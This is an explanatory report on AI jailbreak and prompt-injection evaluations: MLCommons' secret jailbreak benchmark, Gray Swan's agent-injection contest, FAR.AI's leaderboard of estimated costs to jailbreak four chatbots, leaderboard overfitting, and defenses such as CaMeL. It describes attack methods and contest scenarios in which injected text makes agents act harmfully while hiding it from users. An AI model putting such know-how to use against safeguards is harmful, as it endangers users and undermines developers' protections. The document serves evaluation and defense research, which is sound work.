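MLCommons withholds the attacks in version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2026, to limit overfitting and misuse. It explained in detail what it decided to publish.

### What MLCommons tested and what it published

The benchmark uses 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, such as violent crime, hate and invasion of privacy. Maple and colleagues gave them to eight open-weight language models, first in plain form and then rewritten with jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

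That average combines smaller and larger models, which had very different results. The share rose by about 21 percentage points on average among the three smaller models, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to no change. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

The test is narrow because every attack is a single text message, based on a known technique, that doesn't change in response to the model's answers. The results cover only eleven of the twelve attacks because the automated judge mishandled the other one.

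| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's grade and its change under attack; averages over all eight models for each kind of harm and each category of attack | Each model's results for a particular kind of harm or category of attack |
| Attacks | The classification of attack types that guided the choice | The attacks chosen, the finished prompts and the code |
| Judge | The scoring rubric, the stages of judging and the error rates | The models that make up the judge, their instructions and the rules for combining their verdicts |

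MLCommons keeps the complete records, and authorized auditors and trusted researchers can inspect them under controlled conditions. So far, one member organization has reviewed the attack code. Developers got 14 days' notice that their models would be tested, compared with the 90 days that Project Zero allows in coordinated disclosure.

Maple and colleagues withhold each model's results by kind of harm partly to prevent misuse and partly because they decided that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, which their judge isn't yet accurate enough to provide. They expect to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation in a later version, because child-safety experts said these would help organizations that respond to it. For weapons of mass harm, they expect to keep publishing only an average over all the models.

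### How much of the test is secret

Much of what goes into the benchmark is public. Maple and colleagues took the 264 requests from a set of about 12,000 that MLCommons publishes for practice, so a developer could train a model to refuse all of them. The attacks came from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The choice of attacks, their setup and the finished prompts are secret.

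Withholding that much probably limits misuse a little. Maple and colleagues tried different versions of each attack on three models and kept the versions that worked best. The techniques have all been described before, but an attacker who got hold of the collection wouldn't have to repeat the testing.

The secrecy is less useful against overfitting. Developers can read the same papers and train their models to recognize well-known types of jailbreak without knowing which ones MLCommons uses. That might be why three models did better under attack. Maple and colleagues mention this possibility and two others: the models may not have understood the disguised requests, or the judge may not have understood disguised answers. Testers could check by putting harmless requests into the same disguises, since a model that refused those too would be reacting to the disguise.

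Version 1.1 is due to take its requests from a hidden set, which will make the plain half of the test harder to train for. The attacks will still come from the published literature.

In theory, even partial secrecy may help. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an economic model in which an employer pays a worker according to several measures of performance. The employer announces two possible ways of weighting the measures and says it will choose between them at random. A worker who dislikes risk then puts some effort into every measure, and under certain conditions the employer does better than it would by announcing any single weighting. By analogy, developers who don't know which attacks a test will contain have a reason to defend against many kinds. The analogy is weaker if they can guess most of the list.

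### What outsiders cannot check

Maple and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human ones. The judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The second rate can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report at least that share of all answers as unsafe, even if every answer were safe, yet the overall unsafe rate reported under attack was 18.65%.

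Perhaps the answers that people labeled were harder to judge, and the full test produced more plain refusals. The labeled set had 859 answers to only 15 requests, and a single person labeled most of them. An auditor with access could check this, but ordinary readers can't, because MLCommons withholds both the answers and the judge.

MLCommons also reported its own mistake. It had meant to exclude any model that helped create the attacks, but one attack used a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which was also one of the eight models tested. The overlap may have made that model look weaker than it is, although Maple and colleagues calculate that dropping the attack wouldn't change its grade. MLCommons was right to report the overlap, but readers who don't know what the attacks are couldn't have found it themselves.

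Open records have helped outsiders investigate this kind of problem. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* cites SWE-bench, a test of how well AI systems fix software bugs, which publishes logs of the runs behind its leaderboard. After a loophole involving the software's change history was discovered, outsiders could use those logs to see how far it had affected the results. CAISI suggests that operators of hidden tests publish the records for a representative sample of the test.

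Publishing even a sample of the jailbreaks would reveal some working attacks. MLCommons could instead publish some of the safe answers that its judge flagged by mistake, without the prompts. Readers could then see what kind of safe answer the judge misclassifies.

Secrecy also means that some people know more about the attacks than others. Maple's co-authors include people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and Google made two of the eight models. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but readers have to trust MLCommons' internal controls. Truong and colleagues argue that an operator can keep its test material private and still earn such trust by publishing what the test measures and why the scores are valid. Their examples include the face-recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST doesn't show companies its test images, but it publishes its procedures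 and has no product in the ranking.

### Open tests and split tests

JailbreakBench, a benchmark from 2024, uses a fixed set of harmful requests and requires everyone who submits an attack to release the attack prompts, so anyone can rerun a result or check the scoring for errors. Maple and colleagues object that developers can train on open prompts and tune their models to an open judge, which raises scores without making the models safer.

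They cite *BenchRisk* (2025), Sean McGregor and colleagues' study of how benchmarks fail. It found that most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity", meaning they stop being useful almost as soon as they are public. McGregor and several of his co-authors also worked on the MLCommons benchmark, so the study isn't independent of it.

Public test material gets into the training of language models, often perhaps by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong signs of leaked test material in the training of about half of 31 models. Truong and colleagues mention a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems and none of the ten recent ones. Both examples concern tests of ability, so they don't show how much leaked material distorts a ranking of safeguards.

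Publishing only part of the attack set is a compromise. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a benchmark of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, of which 500 are public. Outsiders can study the public prompts to see what the test is like, while the private ones are harder to train on. Three language models judge each answer using a list of yes-or-no questions written for that prompt, and the risk score is the average share of questions that get a yes.

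The leaderboard combines the public and private prompts into a single risk score, so it loses one of the main benefits of a split. Suppose a developer trains on the public prompts and lowers its risk score on them from 40 to 10, while its score on the private ones stays at 40. The combined score would fall to about 25, which looks like a solid improvement, whereas separate scores would show the overfitting.

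Scale AI also names the three models that act as judges, all of which appear in its own ranking. MLCommons keeps its judge models secret so that developers can't tune their systems to them. Truong and colleagues are also concerned about Scale AI's private leaderboards because the company supplies training data to developers. If the training data resemble the test, its customers may have an unintended advantage.

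Private prompts may not stay private, because testing a model that runs on its developer's computers requires sending the developer every prompt. This is one reason the MLCommons benchmark covers only open-weight models, which a tester can run without showing the prompts to the developer. Keeping the prompts secret therefore leaves some of the most widely used chatbots out of the ranking.

### Testing a closed model without revealing the prompts

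In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way around this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which the evaluator couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports two pilots. In one, AVERI, an institute that works on checking AI systems, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons. In the other, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts.

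Both relied on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company running the machine can't read it. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. One party starts the enclave, and the chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software running in it.
2. Both parties check the fingerprint to make sure that it's the software they agreed to.
3. The developer uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts.
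4. Each party approves the other's code, parts of which may be hidden as long as the hidden parts can't send anything out.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the parties have chosen.

Trask and colleagues say that encryption adds less than 5% to computing time. Legal agreements and code review take more effort than the computing.

The protection depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together to defeat it. In these pilots, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection because rewriting it would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI accepted this. The evaluators had much better protection than if they had sent Google their prompts directly, but they had to trust Google more than the method ideally requires.

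Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilots show only that the procedure works. The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, but they were part of its general safety test, not its jailbreak benchmark. A small model on one processor is also an easy case, since the largest models would need many processors working together. Even so, this procedure is the most promising way to include closed models in a secret jailbreak test.

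### What scores reveal about a hidden test

A developer can overfit to a hidden test without seeing any of its cases, because every score carries a little information about them.

Let *n* be the number of test cases and *k* the number of submissions. If the developer had to prepare every submission before seeing any score, this would hardly matter. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard result states that the chance of any score being off by more than *ε* is at most

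2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*).

With 10,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, there is a 95% chance that every score is within about 0.023 of its true value. This guarantee no longer holds once submissions can depend on earlier scores.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem for machine-learning contests. On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of *k*, or roughly as

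√(*k*/*n*).

Under a proposed rule called the Ladder, the leaderboard updates an entrant's score only if a new submission beats their previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that margin. For example, if a defense's attack success rate is 20% and the margin is 1 point, a new version at 19.6% still shows as 20%, while one at 18.3% shows as 18%.

The rule works because it limits how often an entrant learns anything. With a margin of 1 point, a score can improve only about 100 times, no matter how many versions the developer submits. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable margin, the error is at most on the order of

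(log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>.

With 10,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, the two formulas give errors of about 0.32 for an ordinary leaderboard and 0.12 for the Ladder, ignoring constants. With 10,000 submissions, the ordinary leaderboard's error rises to 1, the largest possible, while the Ladder's is still about 0.12. Blum and Hardt also prove that no rule can get the error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*), which is about 0.03 in the first example.

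These are worst cases, and Blum and Hardt found little overfitting when they examined submissions to a real Kaggle contest. By the same rough formulas, the Ladder has no advantage until a developer has made about 125 submissions, so it would add little to a benchmark that comes out once or twice a year. It would be more useful on a site where developers can submit new versions of a filter every day. Even there, the Ladder only keeps scores accurate for cases like those in the test, so it doesn't help against a new kind of attack.

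The rule also works less well when an entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed to keep the error small grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require about ten times as many cases as one.

A large company may not need extra accounts if the operator lets it test several models privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. According to a summary by Trask and colleagues, one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model and published only the best score. Truong and colleagues identify the developer as Meta and add that proprietary models appeared in more of the site's contests than open-weight ones.

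Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the developer learns nothing from them. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The same thing could happen on a leaderboard for defenses, although Chatbot Arena isn't one. An operator can prevent it by publishing every score or by retesting the chosen version on new cases.

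### Replacing the attacks

Even if a secret attack set never leaks, it is fixed, so it doesn't reliably predict how well a defense will work against attackers who adapt. One remedy is to keep collecting new attacks, as antivirus laboratories do with new samples.

The security company Gray Swan does this with public contests, including the one in which people broke all 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios with help from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. In each one, an AI agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and came across material that a contestant could alter. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply to the user.

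The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

These rates don't measure the risk in ordinary use. Contestants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack, which real attackers usually can't, and the organizers had some developers' extra filters turned off. Contestants also put more effort into attacking some models than others. But each contestant saw the models under random false names, which made it hard to favor or target a particular company.

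Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attack that works on the best-defended model is therefore the most dangerous to publish, because it will probably work on the others too.

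Gray Swan used these results to decide what to release. It published the scenarios, the judging system, and 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL but not on any closed model. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) calls these attacks safe to publish because they don't compromise proprietary systems, but they could still be used against people who use Qwen3 VL.

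Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. Only two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, received the full set. They can therefore check all the results, which is more outside scrutiny than most secret tests get. However, CAISI isn't fully independent, because it also helped with the methods of analysis.

The arrangement favors developers who take part, because they can train on attacks that others never see. Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models did best. The false names make it unlikely that Anthropic's role influenced the contestants. But a participating company could have an advantage in later rounds if the new attacks resembled the old ones.

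Gray Swan plans to update the benchmark every quarter with new contests, scenarios and models. Between updates, the saved attacks are a fixed list like any other, and they already rank the models differently than the contest did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the weakest model in the contest, but against the saved attacks it failed 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

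New attacks also make it harder to compare scores over time, because a lower success rate could mean either better defenses or weaker attackers. Running the old attacks on new models helps. The saved attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest, against 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, because some of the attacks were saved because they had beaten it. But at most 369 of them can have been saved for that reason, and even if all of those had worked again, the success rate of the rest against the older model would have been about 36%. The newer model does seem to resist these attacks better. The next contest could test whether it resists new ones as well.

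## Why open attack works in cryptography and how far that carries over

MLCommons chooses its attacks and keeps them secret, whereas cryptographers publish a proposed design in full, invite anyone to break it however they can, and adopt it only if it survives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public contests of this kind since 1997.

### How the contests work

NIST's cipher in the 1990s, DES, had a short key, and by 1998 a purpose-built machine could find a key in 56 hours by trying every possibility. The US government had also promoted a secret cipher, SKIPJACK, and asked five outside experts to examine it. The experts found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but few critics changed their minds, according to Smid (2021), *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a flaw in the system meant to give the government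 access to SKIPJACK keys. Smid, who was responsible for choosing DES's replacement at NIST, wonders whether a larger group of designers would have avoided the flaw.

NIST therefore held a public contest for the new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The agency had no money to pay outside researchers, but it offered the winners the honor of having their cipher become a government standard.

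NIST accepted 15 designs in August 1998 and gave the public until April 1999 to analyze them. Researchers reported major attacks on five. An attack could count as major without being practical. One against the cipher LOKI97 needed about 2<sup>56</sup> (72 quadrillion) blocks of text together with their encrypted versions.

NIST considered choosing the finalists by numerical score, but its reviewers agreed that a thorough quantitative selection was impossible. *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) explains that some candidates had received no comments on their security, while others were reported broken. A candidate with no reported weaknesses might simply not have been examined. The reviewers first narrowed the field on security, then compared the remaining designs on factors such as speed, memory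 use and simplicity.

One proposed score was the security margin. A cipher scrambles its input in repeated rounds, so if 10 rounds are enough to stop every known attack and the design uses 12, the margin is 20%. But a better attack can raise the number of rounds needed, so Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) treat all such margins as estimates in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. Serpent, a finalist that Ross Anderson helped design, used twice as many rounds as its designers thought necessary, which made it slower than the other finalists. Nechvatal and colleagues report that after further public analysis, NIST proposed a different finalist, Rijndael. It became the standard in November 2001.

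In December 2016 NIST called for designs that would withstand quantum computers, which could break the methods now used to agree on keys and sign digital documents. It received 82 submissions and accepted 69. Successive rounds cut these to 26 and then 15, according to *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022). In July 2022 NIST selected four for standardization and kept four others for further study. It published the first three standards in August 2024. NIST is still running a separate contest for more signature schemes, and nine designs remain, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round*.

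### Two designs that failed late

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of the three signature finalists. In 2022 Beullens, a researcher at IBM, recovered its secret key on an ordinary laptop (*Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, 2022). The attack worked on the lowest security level of the contest's second-round version. He estimated that the third-round version would take 256 times as much effort, or about a year and a half on the same laptop.

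SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, failed even later. NIST moved it into the fourth round on July 5, 2022, calling it promising but in need of further study. Twenty-five days later, Doge Protocol's *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), a post on NIST's public forum, reported that Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had broken it at every security level they tried. They used one core of an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2 processor, according to Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU*.

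| Design and claimed security level | Time to recover the key | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, level 1, second-round version | 53 hours on average | Standard laptop |
| SIKE, level 1 | 62 minutes | One processor core |
| SIKE, level 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes | One processor core |
| SIKE, level 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes | One processor core |
| SIKE, level 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes | One processor core |

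The published version of the attack, Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023), cut the time for level 1 to about ten minutes. David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, called the result "legitimate, and very impressive" within minutes of the forum post. Jao mentioned a possible repair but warned that attacks only get better. Less than two weeks later, another forum member pointed to a paper that claimed to break the repaired version too.

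These failures count as a success for open attack because they came before NIST had standardized any of the designs. NIST says its program had validated more than 5,700 implementations of AES by 2020. A similar break in such a widely used standard would have meant replacing thousands of products.

However, NIST had picked Rainbow as a finalist because it thought Rainbow was among the candidates most likely to be ready for standardization soon after the third round. If the attack had come a few years later, Rainbow might already have been a standard.

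### What years of survival are worth

Rainbow had survived for 17 years and the scheme behind SIKE for 11, but a scheme's age is a poor measure of how hard people have tried to break it. Beullens notes that progress against Rainbow seemed to have leveled off after 2008, until its entry in the contest gave researchers a reason to return to it.

Even concentrated attention leaves a lot of risk. Fifteen designs reached the third round in July 2020 after two rounds of public review, and three of them, Rainbow, SIKE and the signature scheme GeMSS, suffered devastating attacks within about two years.

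Long survival under steady attack is better evidence. Classic McEliece, another candidate, relies on a scheme from 1978, and decades of research have only modestly improved the best attack on it. But Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025), in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process*, write that recent progress on other kinds of attack somewhat weakens the argument from the scheme's long history, although those attacks are still far from threatening it.

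NIST responds to this uncertainty by standardizing designs that depend on different mathematical problems. In March 2025 it chose a second method for agreeing on keys, HQC, so that one breakthrough wouldn't leave the world without a usable standard. A company can likewise choose AI safeguards that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, whatever their leaderboard ranks.

### Whether machine-learning defenses meet the same conditions

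At least four conditions help these contests work. Designers state precisely how much work an attack would take, attackers can try any attack, people who break an entry benefit from doing so, and adoption begins only after the attacks are over.

NIST asked designers to make a precise claim by classifying their schemes according to the resources needed to break them. A scheme meets category 1 if the best attack on it takes more resources than finding an AES key by trying all 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities, under any plausible assumption about how to weigh time, memory and hardware. Researchers still disagree about which assumptions are plausible, but the scale allows a design to fall short of its claimed category without being considered broken. NIST thinks two versions of Classic McEliece that claim category 3 meet only category 2, but it remains confident in the scheme.

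Like cryptographers, developers of image-classifier defenses define the attacker's limits, stating exactly how much an attacker may change a picture. But they usually claim a percentage of correct labels, not an amount of work that an attack would take. Developers of language-model defenses mostly report a success rate on listed attacks, which is little help in estimating how much work a new attack would take. When Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries. Although the units differ, it is instructive to compare this with cryptography, where an attack on LOKI97 counted as major even though it needed 72 quadrillion blocks.

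A successful attack on a cipher is also easier to confirm than a successful jailbreak, because you can test whether a recovered key decrypts the messages. With a jailbreak, somebody has to judge whether the answer was harmful enough to count, and that judgment is sometimes wrong.

Machine learning evaluations can let attackers go beyond a fixed list of attacks, and sometimes do. Gray Swan's contestants could write any attack they liked, and RobustBench accepts outside attacks in its "best known" column. Getting enough attention for every entry is harder. NIST's contests reduced the number of designs at each stage, so attackers could concentrate on fewer. A leaderboard tends to grow, and most entries on RobustBench have no recorded attack better than the standard one.

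Researchers earn credit for breaking defenses in both cryptography and AI security. SIKE's designers announced cash prizes for attacks, and Microsoft offered $50,000 for solving a smaller version. Sutherland (2022) says in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the new attack solved this version in less than five minutes. Contests for attacking language models have offered prizes too. But some AI companies reward people who report jailbreaks only if they promise not to publish, so other developers and outside researchers may learn nothing from the finding.

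AI differs most from cryptography in that people adopt AI systems before years of open attack, not after. AES took nearly five years from announcement to standard, and the first post-quantum standards took more than seven from the call for designs. People already use the chatbots on a safeguards ranking, so a published break can harm them at once. Companies also replace their models long before researchers could spend several years attacking them.

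A shorter contest might still work for a filter or a training method that several companies planned to use. The organizers could publish a fixed version, pay people to try to break it for six months, and recommend it only if it survived. Judging by the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked, perhaps no defense would survive. Buyers would benefit from learning that before they installed anything.

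Cryptographers have another advantage that contest rules can't supply. A small increase in the size of a cipher can greatly increase the computation an attack needs while barely slowing the cipher's users. Rainbow's designers enlarged it slightly between the second and third rounds, which multiplied the computation needed for Beullens's attack by 256. No known setting does this for a language model's safeguards. Cryptography also has a clear secret, the key, which makes Kerckhoffs' principle workable, whereas a chatbot's safeguards usually have to work without one.

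### Guarantees for image classifiers

Some defenses have a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack of a stated kind, including ones nobody has invented yet. For image classifiers, this is called certified robustness.

The best-known method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the classifier label each copy and reports the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label cannot change if the total alteration to the picture is smaller than

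*R* = *σ* × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*),

where *σ* is the amount of noise, *p* is a lower bound on the chance that a noisy copy gets that label, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The total alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *σ* is 0.25 and *p* is 99%, *R* is about 0.58. Because the tester estimates *p* from a sample, there is a very small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

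The method's first version guaranteed correct labels for 49% of ImageNet photographs against alterations of up to 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised that to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using an existing image generator to remove the noise before classification.

An alteration of 0.5 is small. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 color values, so spreading the alteration evenly would move each value by about a third of a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. An attacker can instead concentrate it in a few places, but the guarantee doesn't cover a rotation or sticker that changes the color values by more than the limit. Certifying one picture also requires classifying thousands of noisy copies of it.

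Guarantees reduce accuracy more when an attacker may change every color value by several steps. The proven classifier on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table labels fewer than half of the pictures correctly even when they are unaltered. It would beat the leader only if someone found an attack that more than halved the leader's score. That seems unlikely for a plain adversarially trained classifier, but the new attack on dummy-class defenses lowered one defense's score below the accuracy that the proven classifier guarantees.

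### Limiting what injected text can do

Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model will recognize every malicious instruction. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, CaMeL, that does not need one. It assumes that injected text may fool a model and limits what can happen as a result. Carlini and Tramèr, who have broken many other defenses, helped design it.

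Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill that a plumber has emailed. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the plumber's email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and extracts the two values.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
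4. Before the payment, the software checks a security policy. The policy might allow payments only to accounts the user has approved, and otherwise ask the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step that forwards the user's other messages, because the program was complete before any model read the email. But it can still make the second model return the wrong account number, so the policy has to check where the money is going.

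The guarantee is therefore only as good as the policy, which somebody has to write for each tool. If the policy requires approval too often, users may start approving everything. CaMeL also doesn't stop an injection that only makes a summary false, since no forbidden action takes place. It isn't meant to stop jailbreaks either, because it treats the user as trusted.

In tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and processed nearly three times as much text. The 7-point loss looks modest beside PIGuard's. PIGuard was the most effective filter in Nasr and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it kept the agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and setups. Like other plan-then-execute designs, CaMeL is a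 poor fit for open-ended requests such as "do whatever this email asks".

Guarantees still need outside scrutiny. During the post-quantum contest, researchers found a flaw in the security proof of SPHINCS+, a design NIST later selected, and its designers corrected the proof. Even when a proof is sound, the software may be faulty, or the threat model may leave out what attackers actually do.

If the proofs hold, a leaderboard could rank these defenses by how many tasks they complete, or how many pictures they label correctly, under the same guarantee. Developers could tune their defenses to raise that score without weakening the guarantee, and attackers would learn little from a low rank about how to break a defense.

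## Whether public rankings make developers improve their safeguards

No one has proven that the safeguards on today's chatbots are secure, so buyers and attackers both have to judge them by tests. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, which opened on July 29, 2026, shows which of four leading models is weakest and lists the estimated cost of breaking each one. This gives attackers a target, but it also gives two large companies a public reason to improve their safeguards.

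### How FAR.AI tested four models

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of these techniques because developers often block the exact wording of well-known attacks. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

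They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they tested them in three stages. A combination had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then at least half of 24 new ones, and finally at least 75% of all 72. One that passed all three counted as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain.

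| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the red-teamer | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The red-teamer's experience helped a lot. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

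*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates one result when it says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal one against Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What the prices mean

The $58 and $278 figures come from dividing what FAR.AI spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also give a more careful estimate, roughly

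cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination.

This version assumes an attacker who screens each combination cheaply before testing it properly, and it raises the cost if the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of one another. Outside biology, the estimated cost ranges by domain from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. The launch post's statement that both models broke for under $300 therefore depends on the simpler method. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay about 5 to 11 times as much. None of these choices changed the order of the models, so the order is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

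The $14,000 figure is a statistical limit. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of all such combinations would. An attacker trying combinations at random would then need at least 333 tries on average, although a lucky one could need far fewer. The same limit applies wherever FAR.AI found nothing that worked, including for Grok and Gemini in biology. Because the limit depends on how much FAR.AI searched, it can't show whether Claude is stronger than GPT.

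Errors by the automated judge may also partly explain the biology result. When checked against human reviewers' verdicts, FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks, but it missed 23.6% of successful ones and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the 75% threshold. The best jailbreaks may be easier for the judge to recognize, since ten reached the threshold against an older model, Grok 4.3.

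The judge's mistakes don't explain the gap between the companies. The reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen answers from earlier Claude and GPT models under attack and found no successful jailbreaks.

### Why FAR.AI calls it a minimum bar

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which asks developers to withstand easily available attacks by using publicly described defenses that other developers already run. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it lacks protection that its competitors have. Bontchev wanted antivirus testers to use the WildList in much the same way.

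The test leaves out adaptive attacks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Adaptive attacks broke all twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues examined, so the zeros for Claude and GPT probably make those models look safer than they are.

A ranking is most likely to do good when it sets a minimum bar, because developers near the bottom can meet it without inventing anything. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including separate filters for requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. If one layer misses an attack, another may catch it.

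A developer could still overfit to the 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues found that the random attacks and the red-teamer's attacks tended to succeed on the same combinations of model and domain, with a correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations. But both sets of attacks used the same techniques, so the correlation is weak evidence of how a model would handle a new technique.

FAR.AI redacted its public report, but it gave developers the full version before publication and offers it on request to governments, safety institutes and established researchers. It did publish the cost of breaking each model in each domain, the kind of breakdown that MLCommons withheld. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13, so SpaceXAI had at most a little over two weeks to fix anything before the results came out, far less than the 90 days that Project Zero allows.

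### Whether attackers used the table

No published evidence shows that anyone has chosen Grok 4.5 because the leaderboard listed it as the cheapest of the four models to jailbreak.

On July 14, two weeks before the leaderboard opened, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) had already reported that a simple jailbreak worked on Grok's image generator. But the same jailbreak had also worked on ChatGPT, so the report helped attackers choose between models less than a ranking does.

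Attackers may also try several models without a ranking to guide them. A University of Cambridge report that Timm and colleagues cite found evidence that members of Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other chatbots to plan violence, so the group hadn't limited itself to the models with the weakest safeguards.

Developers could use their own records to check whether the ranking guided attackers. If it did, requests for help with weapons should have risen more on Grok than on Claude or GPT after July 29. No developer appears to have published such figures.

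### Whether developers responded

Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, said the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Anthropic said its result reflected sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't respond to a reporter's request for comment.

Shah's objection has some merit. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker. However, they counted only jailbreaks that worked on most requests in some of the most dangerous domains, which excludes many trivial ones.

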